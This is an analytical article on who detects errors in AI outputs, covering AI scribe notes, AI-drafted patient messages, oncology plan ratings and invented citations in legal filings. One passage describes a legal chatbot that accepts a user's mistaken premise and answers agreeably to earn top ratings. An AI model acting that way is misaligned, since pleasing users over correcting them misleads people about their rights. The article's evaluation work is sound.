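A Dutch study of an AI scribe shows that one group can be content while another is correcting errors. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 GPs, about half before the GPs began using the scribe. They gave patients a questionnaire and interviewed 48 whose GP had been using the scribe.

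There was no detectable change on any of the questionnaire's five scales, which covered communication, emotions after the visit and similar subjects. Most patients had not noticed the microphone or the software, but the GPs had to check and adjust nearly every summary. Several GPs said that the summaries sometimes lacked essential information or risk factors, and almost all said that the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly.

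We can infer little about patients' judgement from this difference, because they rated the consultation and the errors were in a note written for the GP. Van Linschoten and colleagues didn't test whether patients can detect a scribe's errors. The notes made with the scribe also contained about 20% fewer symptoms than earlier notes. Some of the missing symptoms may have been irrelevant, or the later patients may have mentioned fewer, but a patient shown the note could have said whether it left out something important.

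The interviews did reveal things that GPs were less likely to report. Almost all the GPs thought the scribe made no difference to how they dealt with patients, because they barely typed during consultations anyway. But some patients felt they had received more attention, and a few noticed more eye contact. A few also said the scribe might make it slightly harder to talk about psychological problems. If a patient keeps quiet for that reason, a reviewer who compares the note with the recording won't find out.

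### Studies that can't measure agreement

Some studies that appear to compare groups have them rate different things. In *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning*, Spiess, Zitu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of OncoBrain, a system that drafts cancer treatment plans, from three groups of clinicians. Five cancer subspecialists reviewed 50 cases, 14 other physicians completed 78 reviews, and eight advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, completed 45. Several of the researchers belong to the company behind OncoBrain.

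| Average rating out of 5 | Subspecialists | Other physicians | Advanced practice providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concerns about safety or misinformation | 4.80 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| Reliable citations and evidence | 4.75 | 4.28 | 4.70 |
| Fits smoothly into the workflow | 4.50 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Saves time | 5.00 | 3.89 | 3.60 |

The groups disagreed most about whether OncoBrain saves time. Every subspecialist review gave it full marks, while the advanced practice providers rated it much lower. This may reflect their different jobs, which would matter to a hospital deciding who should use the system. But the subspecialists reviewed a separate set of cases, drafted with an older language model than the other cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

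No subspecialist rated a plan below 4 for safety, but at least one other physician gave a 1, and at least one advanced practice provider gave a 2. Either the plans the subspecialists rated were safer, or the other clinicians saw or imagined dangers that a subspecialist would not have. Having a subspecialist read the low-scoring plans would be a quick way to find out.

In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in China and collected questions they had asked AI systems. Seven physicians then rated four AI systems' answers to some of those questions. The patients did not rate the answers, so the study can't measure agreement between patients and physicians. Its design is still useful for expert review, because the patients' concerns helped determine what the physicians looked for. The physicians found the systems good at explaining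 facts but often weak at warning about risks and recognising when a question needed a doctor.

### Using disagreement to look for missed failures

A hospital can't tell from the correlation between two groups' ratings how many failures either group has missed. Suppose reviewers and patients judge the same 1,000 chatbot conversations, of which 40 contain a serious fault. Reviewers flag 100 conversations and catch 20 of the faults. Patients also flag 100, including 10 that the reviewers flagged. That is exactly the overlap expected by chance, so the correlation between the groups is zero.

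The table shows two hospitals where all of this is true. At one, patients flagged conversations because something had gone wrong, and at the other they flagged conversations that were too long.

| Conversations | Number | Serious faults if patients noticed errors | Serious faults if patients disliked length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by reviewers, including the ten flagged by both groups | 100 | 20 | 20 |
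| Flagged by patients only | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Flagged by neither group | 810 | 0 | 20 |

The correlation is zero at both hospitals, even though patients' flags are extremely valuable at one and worthless for safety at the other. A high correlation wouldn't show whether the flags are valuable either, because the same fluent but wrong answers may mislead both groups.

The hospital has to check some of the conversations on which the groups disagree. If 20 of the 90 that only patients flagged contain serious faults, a random sample of ten has a 93% chance of including at least one. The person checking should know what the patient objected to, because someone reading only the transcript could also miss the fault. The hospital should also check a larger sample of the 810 conversations that nobody flagged. If faults are just as common there, the patients' flags are no better than picking conversations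 at random.

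## Errors that expert reviewers pass and others notice

Comparing ratings can show which group noticed a real fault only if the faults are known independently. AI-written clinical notes are useful for this because a recording or transcript often shows what the note should have contained. Researchers can then count the AI's errors and work out who could have noticed each one.

### How often AI-written notes are wrong

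In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the drafts for errors (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The scribe had left out something the physician would have included in 18% of these drafts, made something up in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

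These physicians judged notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterward, so they were not expert reviewers in the usual sense. They could notice a missing detail that no transcript would contain, such as how a rash looked. They had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most checked fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the sample may not be typical.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared notes with transcripts instead. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients made up 57 of the consultations, 45 were US outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Language models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one error. A physician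 on the research team upheld 20 of 21 unrefuted errors in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate set.

No clinician had approved these notes, and Taylor's physicians also judged unsigned drafts. Both studies therefore measure the errors a doctor has to catch before signing, not the ones doctors miss.

The figure of one note in three also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues tested this on 115 of their notes. The panel, told to refute an error whenever it reasonably could, flagged 27.8% of the notes. One of the panel's models flagged 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Other choices mattered less. Excluding the consultations the researchers wrote would raise the overall rate to about 37%, and excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented, would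 lower it to 24.8%.

Clinicians' own notes also contain errors, which neither study counted for comparison. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes. In it, the AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

### Why omissions are hard to find

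*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two AI scribes on scripts based on real visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then checked the draft notes for errors. They found errors in 31 of 44 drafts, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Biro points out that a clinician can recognise a wrong statement when reading the draft but has to remember the visit to notice an omission, which is harder after seeing several more patients.

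Only 23.1% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit were omissions. The audit's strict standard could explain that low share, even if reviewers who compare documents notice missing information as well as people who took part in the conversation do. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, often rejecting an omission because the missing fact seemed unimportant or appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox's and Taylor's results are also much closer when counted by note instead of by error, with an omission in 15.4% of Fox's notes and 18% of Taylor's.

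The evidence about automated reviewers is firmer. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), tested whether language models could tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. A specially developed prompt caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. A hospital that relies on a language model to review its notes should therefore expect to miss most omissions.

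### What a reviewer can't see in the record

Even a careful reviewer with the full transcript can't confirm some errors. In one of the chest-pain consultations in Fox and colleagues' audit, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A reviewer can tell that the transcript doesn't support this, but the patient can say whether it is true. This matters because a falsely recorded allergy could keep aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

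The transcript is also a poor guide to what people did in the room. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and the panel caught these errors because a doctor can't examine a patient's chest by telephone. In a face-to-face visit, a doctor may examine a patient without speaking, so the transcript can look the same whether or not the examination took place, but the patient knows whether it did.

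People notice other errors only when they try to use the note. One scribe recorded an ECG, a tracing of the heart's activity, as done in clinic when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. A reviewer could spot the wrong wording, but the transcript ends too early to show whether the test took place, so the next clinician who needs the result will find out.

Harm can also take weeks to appear. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) recounts a Reddit post by a physician assistant on medical leave, who found that AI-written notes of their own appointments gave wrong start dates for symptoms and listed acute problems as chronic. Other clinicians copied the mistakes into later notes, and the patient wrote that the errors were "creating so many hurdles" now that their record was under scrutiny. How common this is can't be judged from one anonymous post, but the case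 shows how a reviewer can underrate an error, since Fox's panel rated only two of 44 findings about invented dates as highly important.

The next table matches failures to the people most likely to have the information needed to notice them.

| Failure | Best placed to notice it | Why a reviewer of the record may pass it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact about the patient's history, medicines or allergies | Patient or carer | The fact was inaudible, or nobody mentioned it |
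| An examination or discussion that never happened | Patient, and the clinician who held the visit | A silent examination leaves no words in a transcript |
| A score or handover that doesn't fit the patient's present state | Bedside nurse | The record may lack what the nurse can see |
| A planned test recorded as done | The clinician who next needs the result | The transcript ends before anyone books the test |
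| A prescription that clashes with another medicine | Pharmacist | The other medicine may be only in the pharmacy's records |
| Advice that leads to harm days later | Patient, or whoever treats them next | The reviewer sees the advice but not the result |
| A wrong dose, an outdated guideline or a missed rare diagnosis | Doctor or pharmacist with the right expertise | The reviewer can see it but may not be looking |

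Real errors don't always fit these rows. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin cream, and the scribe wrote down cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. If the clinician issued the prescription separately, the pharmacist would dispense the cream and never learn that the note was wrong. If somebody later prescribed from the note, the pharmacist would see an ordinary request for a common drug. The patient, who expected a cream and got tablets, would be the most likely to object.

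### Doctors who pass mistakes on

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on a simulation that measured what doctors let through. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before sending it. Four drafts contained planted errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
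- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 doctors, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

These doctors had the necessary expertise and could read the patient's message, so they missed the errors through inattention or misplaced trust. Adding another doctor could help catch such errors. If two doctors each have a 65% chance of missing an error and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss it 42% of the time. With three doctors, the figure is 27%, though it will be higher if a plausible draft misleads them all in the same way.

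Doctors may send bad drafts less often in practice than in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live deployment in which clinicians used 2.6% of AI drafts with little or no editing. In two other deployments, clinicians used 12% and 20% of the drafts in any form. Doctors who can ignore a draft and write their own reply have less opportunity to pass on its mistakes.

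Doctors reviewing draft notes have the advantage of having been at the visit, but they vary greatly in how much they change. Taylor and colleagues obtained the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of them unchanged. Many of those drafts were probably fine, since physicians found no errors worth marking down in 68% of the drafts they rated. Still, some physicians changed an average of 2% of a draft's words and others 69%, a wide range even allowing for differences in specialty and style.

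If doctors missed serious errors in notes as often as the doctors in the simulation missed errors in messages, they would sign about 3.5% of notes with a serious error still in them, or about 260 of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot. This estimate is probably too high, because a doctor remembers at least part of the visit.

Doctors do catch many errors. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 UK GPs who used scribes in August 2025. About a third said errors occurred often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe used by Dutch cardiologists turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". But in Fox's audit, a scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with the blood-pressure drug nifedipine, an error that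 looks normal on the page.

Official guidance on AI scribes nevertheless treats review by the clinician as the central safeguard. Atiku (2026) reports this in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them directly. The guidance doesn't define what support clinicians need during their work to detect inventions and omissions, and Atiku recommends protected time for review. One of the Dutch GPs studied by van Linschoten and colleagues kept making personal notes, which gave the GP something to check the scribe against.

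### Patients who read their notes

Patients have found many errors in notes their clinicians had already shared with them. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. Among 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake at some time. Of those, 42.3%, or about 9% of all the readers, called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

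Patients were well placed to see many of the mistakes. Among the 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes that the researchers sorted, the largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%) and medical history (23.9%), followed by medicines or allergies (14.0%). A further 6.7% concerned the physical examination, including examinations that the patient said never took place. Another 6.7% concerned discussions that the patient said never happened, such as a warning about the risks of an injection. Fox and colleagues found AI scribes making both kinds of error. In 6.5% of the 356 descriptions, the patient had been reading notes about somebody else.

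One patient carried a BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, but the note said the patient did not. The patient caught the error, which a professional had passed. By the patient's account, the clinician was surprised and corrected it immediately.

The survey doesn't show how many of the other reports were right, because Bell and colleagues counted the mistakes patients perceived without verifying them. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, in which 26 of 210 patients identified errors, notes that some reports may be disagreements with the clinician. Only 21.7% of the people Bell's team invited replied, and those who had found a mistake had more reason to reply. Even so, if only a quarter of the serious reports were correct, more than 500 patients would have found a serious error.

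The notes also dated from before AI scribes were in general use, so the survey can't show how well patients would check AI-written ones. Patients should easily spot a drug they have never taken or an examination they never had, but they would probably be worse at spotting a wrong dose that looks reasonable. In one of Fox's consultations, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe recorded half that dose. A patient might notice the error if they remembered the instruction, but not from general knowledge.

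Some patients are much more likely than others to report a mistake. In Bell's survey, 25.6% of people with a master's or doctoral degree had found one, compared with 12.0% of those who had not gone beyond high school. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake. With AI scribes, it seems unlikely that such a gap would arise because these patients' notes had fewer mistakes, since 31% of GPs in Blease and colleagues' survey said that scribes made more errors when the patient's main language was not English. The patients whose notes most need checking may therefore be the least able to check them, and a hospital that relied on patients' reports could wrongly conclude that its scribe worked well for them.

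Patients who notice an error don't always report it, either. In a national Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, half of the mental health patients had found an error in their record and about a third had found an omission. Of those who had found either, 41% did nothing about it, and the figure was almost the same for other patients. A hospital could probably collect some of these missing reports by putting a correction button beside the note.

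### When nurses disagree with a score

A bedside nurse can see that a patient has become confused or grey since the last set of observations, which risk-scoring software may still be using. A nurse can also notice when an automated handover leaves out how frightened a patient is of being moved. These are good reasons to let nurses challenge the software, although a challenge does not prove that the software was wrong.

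Nurses' unions and other organisations can survey members on whether they have seen automated scores that conflicted with their own judgement. The answers measure the share of nurses who have seen such a conflict, which can be far higher than the error rate. Suppose one score in 100 is wrong, and each nurse sees 100 scores a month and recognises every error. By the end of the month, 63% of the nurses will have seen at least one wrong score. A headline that 63% of nurses had found errors in the software's scores and the vendor's claim of 99% accuracy would both be true.

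A hospital can measure the error rate by recording each score, the nurse's own assessment and what happened to the patient over the next day. If 100 patients had low scores but worried their nurses, and 30 of them needed urgent treatment, the nurses caught many patients whom the scores missed. The hospital also needs to check some patients who worried nobody, because nurses may trust a wrong score. Most participants in Morey and colleagues' experiment followed even misleading predictions.

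The nurse should record an assessment before seeing the score. Otherwise, the score may influence the assessment, and agreement between the two will mean little.

### Errors that take an expert to find

Patients and nurses can't replace expert reviewers, because some dangerous errors are consistent with everything a patient knows. A parent who reads that a vomiting child probably has a stomach bug has no reason to suspect ketoacidosis. The parent will notice if the child gets worse, but by then the reply has already delayed treatment. Someone who receives outdated vaccination advice may never find out that it was outdated.

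In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, radiation oncologists judged AI-drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. They thought about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. In another study, 30 lay people rated replies to patients' messages, and their satisfaction did not always match clinicians' ratings of the information.

Experts can also catch errors that patients might miss. The Dutch cardiologists once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft note, after a patient had described their cancer treatment. The patient might well have been continuing chemotherapy and seen nothing odd. A cardiologist could tell at once that a heart clinic should not give that advice. Another doctor reading the note later might have taken it as a considered opinion.

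### Testing every group on the same errors

None of these studies gave the same known errors to patients, nurses, pharmacists and doctors. The studies' detection rates can't be compared directly, because Bell's patients read notes written by people, while the doctors in the simulation checked AI messages with errors chosen by researchers.

Fox and colleagues suggest testing how many of their audit's errors a signing clinician would catch. Nurses and pharmacists could take the same test, but it would be unfair to patients, whose main advantage is knowing their own lives. A patient reading a stranger's note would not know, for example, whether the stranger is allergic to aspirin.

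A fair comparison would have to use real patients' notes. With consent, a hospital could show each AI draft, before anyone corrected it, separately to the patient, the doctor who saw them, a pharmacist and an outside reviewer. Somebody would then have to use recordings, dispensing records and later events to decide which reported errors were real. Asking a panel of clinicians to vote would not be enough. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

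The study would also need to be fairly large. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, about 53 in 1,000 would have one. If a group caught half of those errors, the estimate of its detection rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The most useful result would be how many errors each group caught that the others missed. Suppose doctors catch 60% of the serious errors and patients catch 40%. If the two groups catch errors independently, 24% of the errors get past both. If patients catch only errors that doctors also catch, 40% get past both, the same as with doctors alone.

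## Clients, opposing lawyers and judges as raters of legal AI

Opposing lawyers have a motive to find fault with an AI system's work, because their side gains when a citation in a brief the system helped to write turns out to be wrong. Nobody in a hospital has the same motive to search an AI scribe's note for errors. The other groups have closer parallels in medicine. Clients are in much the same position as patients, supervising lawyers check drafts as senior doctors do, and judges and their staff depend on documents that somebody else prepared.

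### How US states survey people about judges

The closest thing to multisource feedback in law is judicial performance evaluation, which a number of US states run. Polls of lawyers about judges go back to the 1870s. The official programmes matter most in states where the public votes on whether a judge stays in office, because voters usually know little about the judge. A commission typically surveys people who have dealt with the judge and uses the results in its advice to voters.

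Colorado surveys lawyers separately from a second group of court staff, jurors, litigants and witnesses, including police officers. Any citizen can join the second group through an open survey. Colorado Judicial Performance's *2023 Judicial Performance Survey Report for Judge Graham B. Peper* (2023) shows how few useful answers such a survey can produce. Nineteen lawyers replied (18%), but only three knew enough about the judge. Eleven of the 13 non-lawyers did, and nobody used the open survey. If lawyers' ratings of judges are as noisy as Ramsey's peer ratings of doctors, the average of three has a reliability coefficient of only 0.39. Asking raters whether they know enough is a good precaution, since the other 16 lawyers might otherwise have scored the judge on reputation. However, one judge's report can't show what is typical.

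Lawyers' ratings also seem to put some judges at a disadvantage. In Clark County, Nevada, between 1998 and 2008, lawyers rated female and minority judges significantly lower than male and white judges, and objective measures of performance did not explain the gap. Those measures are crude, so real differences in performance could explain part of it. In Colorado between 2002 and 2012, men's and women's results differed significantly in the lawyers' survey and again at the commission stage, which depended heavily on that survey. Surveying several groups does little to protect against one group's bias if that group's scores decide the result.

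Gill and Oganesyan (2015) found that female judges did disproportionately worse on some measures in Utah too. The Utah survey also distinguished poorly between judges, and respondents gave much the same answers to questions about different qualities. Dutch patients' ratings of doctors likewise amounted to a single judgement. An AI system has no sex or race, but a lawyer who distrusts AI could mark it down on every question.

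IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, designed its questionnaire for court staff to reduce the influence of general impressions. Before scoring a judge, staff write down specific things they remember the judge doing. IAALS promises on the form that nobody will see these notes, which are only meant to jog the rater's memory. A court clerk rating an AI system could start by recalling the last few AI-assisted filings, including any that needed correcting.

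### Whether clients can judge legal work

Surveys of law firms' clients mostly find high satisfaction with everything. Clients feel more confident judging how well a lawyer communicates than judging legal competence. Patients rarely gave low ratings to doctors whose employers had referred them for poor performance, so clients are unlikely to be much better at spotting a weak legal argument.

Researchers can compare clients' opinions with a review of their files by other lawyers. They collected both in an English legal aid pilot that compared solicitors with advisers who were not lawyers, on matters such as housing, debt and immigration. According to a summary by IAALS, 867 clients answered a survey about cases closed in the last week of August 1999, and experienced reviewers graded closed files. Solicitors and non-lawyers were equally likely to receive failing grades. The project also sent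 "model clients", people posing as clients with a prepared problem, to see advisers. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, who worked on the pilot, later discussed how clients' views compared with file reviews in *What clients know* (2003).

The three methods cover different parts of the work. A reviewer can see from the file that the adviser missed a deadline, but not that a tenant mentioned a disability the adviser never wrote down. The tenant knows they mentioned it, but may not realise that it could have decided the case. A model client knows both what was said and why it mattered, because the researchers wrote the problem.

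The pilot's survey went out in November, at least two months after the cases had closed, so most clients presumably knew the outcome, which may have affected their answers. Transform Justice, a charity that studies the English courts, reports that criminal legal aid firms often ask for feedback by text message at the end of a case. Few clients reply, and lawyers give the answers little weight because they think only clients who went free praise them.

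Suppose clients rate a legal AI system 4.5 out of 5 after winning and 2.5 after losing, whatever the quality of its work. A system used in cases where 70% of clients win would average 3.9, and an equally good one used where 40% win would average 3.3. Surveying clients before the result avoids this, but they then have little evidence of whether the advice was right. A firm could ask clients early about facts, such as whether they understood the next deadline, and have a reviewer judge the quality of the legal advice.

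*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people who use legal chatbots without a lawyer often describe their situation in lay terms or start from a popular misconception about the law. The most worrying case it describes is a model that accepts the mistaken premise and builds its answer on it. A tenant might believe that having no written lease means having no rights, and ask only how soon they must leave. If the chatbot answers that question politely, the tenant may give it the top rating, especially as people tend to rate agreement highly. A lawyer reading the same conversation would notice that the chatbot never questioned the premise.

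An evaluation of a legal-help chatbot should have users and lawyers rate the same conversations, and follow up with users to learn what they did next. A law school in Glasgow has piloted the use of model clients, trained lay people who act out a client's problem and then assess how the trainee lawyer communicated. Testers could do the same with a chatbot, holding back one decisive fact to see whether the chatbot asks about it.

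### How many invented citations courts have found

The best-documented failure of legal AI is hallucination, in which a model invents a court case or a quotation, or misdescribes a real case. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the cases include judges' own orders.

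The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But the recent figures may still rise, because some cases are added late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 from the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

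Newer models have not always invented fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one. Models released since then may do better.

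Most of the people caught had no lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Error rates can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many fabrications went unnoticed.

The database is also a poor guide to which product to buy, because 466 of the 587 lawyer entries list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A law firm that wanted to learn from its own mistakes could record which AI tool it used for each filing, then add any later objection from an opponent or a court.

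### Who finds them

Charlotin's database has no column for who discovered the error, but individual cases show that opponents often do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the airline's lawyers and the court both challenged at least six invented decisions. The lawyers who had cited them responded with copies that ChatGPT had also made up.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage case in which the opposing lawyer spotted six invented cases in an opening appeal brief. The lawyer who had cited them kept adding more, until the appeal papers contained 23. The association also describes a trademark case in which an opponent found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations.

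Opposing lawyers can also catch errors that a large firm's own reviewers miss. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors in a filing. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review missed them, even though it had policies and compulsory training on AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the mistakes, and Sullivan & Cromwell phoned to thank it.

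Many lawyers have no colleagues to review their drafts. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing had errors that AI was known or suspected to have caused. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 65 were lawyers working alone. This doesn't prove that working alone causes the errors, since a great many lawyers work alone, but for those 65, the first person besides the lawyer who could have caught the errors was an outsider.

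Sometimes opponents miss the errors too. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025) describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal in which the court itself discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not alerted it to the fakes. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that a Minneapolis court likewise objected to being "the last line of defense" against fictional cases.

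Refusing fees gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to check the other side's filings, and courts also reward those who do. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court order requiring a lawyer to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time spent on AI fabrications. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope.

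A court could estimate how many filings with invented citations go undetected by having a clerk check a sample of filings before seeing the opponent's reply. Suppose that in 1,000 filings, opponents find 30 with invented citations, clerks find 20, and 12 filings appear on both lists. The clerks caught 12 of the opponents' 30, or 40%. If the clerks' 20 are also 40% of all the filings with invented citations, the total is 50. The two groups found 38 between them, so both missed the other 12. The true number is probably higher, because the crudest fakes are easy for both groups to spot, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

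### How one invented case reached a court order

A dispute over a dog shows how many people can let the same invented court case through. Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of Kyra, a dog who lived with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's side relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent case that had supposedly held in 1984 that custody should depend on the emotional well-being of the people involved. The steps below come from the California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026).

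| Who handled the citation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Munoz, the client | She took *Twigg* from a Reddit article that a paralegal friend had sent her, and cited it in her declaration to the court |
| Roxanne Bonar, her lawyer and cousin | She filed the declaration, and cited *Twigg* and a second non-existent decision in a letter to the other side |
| Torres's lawyer | The reply to the declaration did not question *Twigg*, and the lawyer then drafted a court order that cited both cases |
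| The court commissioner hearing the dispute | The commissioner approved the order, which denied Torres custody |

Anyone who had looked up the reference given for *Twigg* would have found a criminal case. Bonar's own side had put the citations in the family court's official record, but she later said she had assumed they were vetted because they were in that record.

Torres's side did not object to the fake citations until at least ten months after the hearing, when the appeal court had already dismissed his appeal for failure to file an opening brief. He raised them only in his second motion to revive the appeal. Bonar called the accusation baseless and supplied further references and an exact date for *Twigg*, all fictitious. When the appeal court told her to produce a copy of the case, she admitted that it did not exist.

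The appeal court held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on invented cases but left the order in place. Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations. The court fined Bonar $5,000 and ordered a report to the State Bar, according to Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries*.

Nobody established that AI wrote the Reddit article. Bonar conceded that some of her fictitious information may have come from AI tools, but could not remember where the extra details came from. The case is therefore better evidence about the people who check legal documents than about any AI system.

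### What opponents can and can't report

If an opposing lawyer reports that a brief cites an invented case, the report is useful whatever the lawyer's motives, because a clerk can look up the citation in a minute or two. A score out of five can't be checked this way. Opposing lawyers have a reason to mark down a strong brief, since it makes their job harder, and they might even give a poor tool top marks in the hope that the other side keeps using it. Averaging many of their scores would not correct for these motives, so a law firm should collect their specific objections and ignore their general opinions.

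Opposing lawyers also have no reason to mention errors that help them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI's legal mistakes as ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opposing lawyer will gladly expose a fake case, but would be foolish to point out that a brief has left out the client's best argument.

| Error in the AI system's work | The opponent's likely response | Who else could catch it |
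|---|---|---|
| An invented case that supports the client | Report it | A court clerk |
| A real case that doesn't support the client's point | Report it, after reading the case | The judge |
| The client's best argument left out | Say nothing | A supervising lawyer |
| A contract clause that exposes the client to a loss | Say nothing, and sign | Another lawyer on the client's side |
| Wrong advice to drop a valid claim | None, because no opponent sees the advice | A lawyer who reviews a sample of conversations |

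In the last two rows, no court may ever see the work. A contract may go unread for years until the parties fall out. The person who made a faulty will is dead by the time anyone needs it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that the time limit for a claim has passed, the worker gives up, so no opponent corrects the mistake and there is no judgment for Charlotin to record. The worker may even be grateful for a quick, clear answer. Someone qualified has to read a sample of this advice, because neither complaints nor court records will show how often it is wrong.

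Even in court, the check depends on who the opponent is. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers usually lack access to commercial legal databases, and that free US databases are incomplete. In Canada, where one free database covers all the courts, a tribunal said checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search". The check could also weaken if both sides rely on AI. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers after learning that both had used AI to argue.

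Software can do some of the searching for errors. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems mainly on excerpts from real appeal briefs in which they had planted errors. The most thorough system, based on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were right. Another, using Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its warnings were right. Most of the systems were good at finding citations to cases that didn't exist but bad at finding wrong page references.

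As it becomes easier to check whether a case exists, finding the remaining errors will more often require reading the case and thinking about the argument. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), an opinion article, describes a growing number of polished filings in which every citation is real but the arguments show no sign of a lawyer's judgement.

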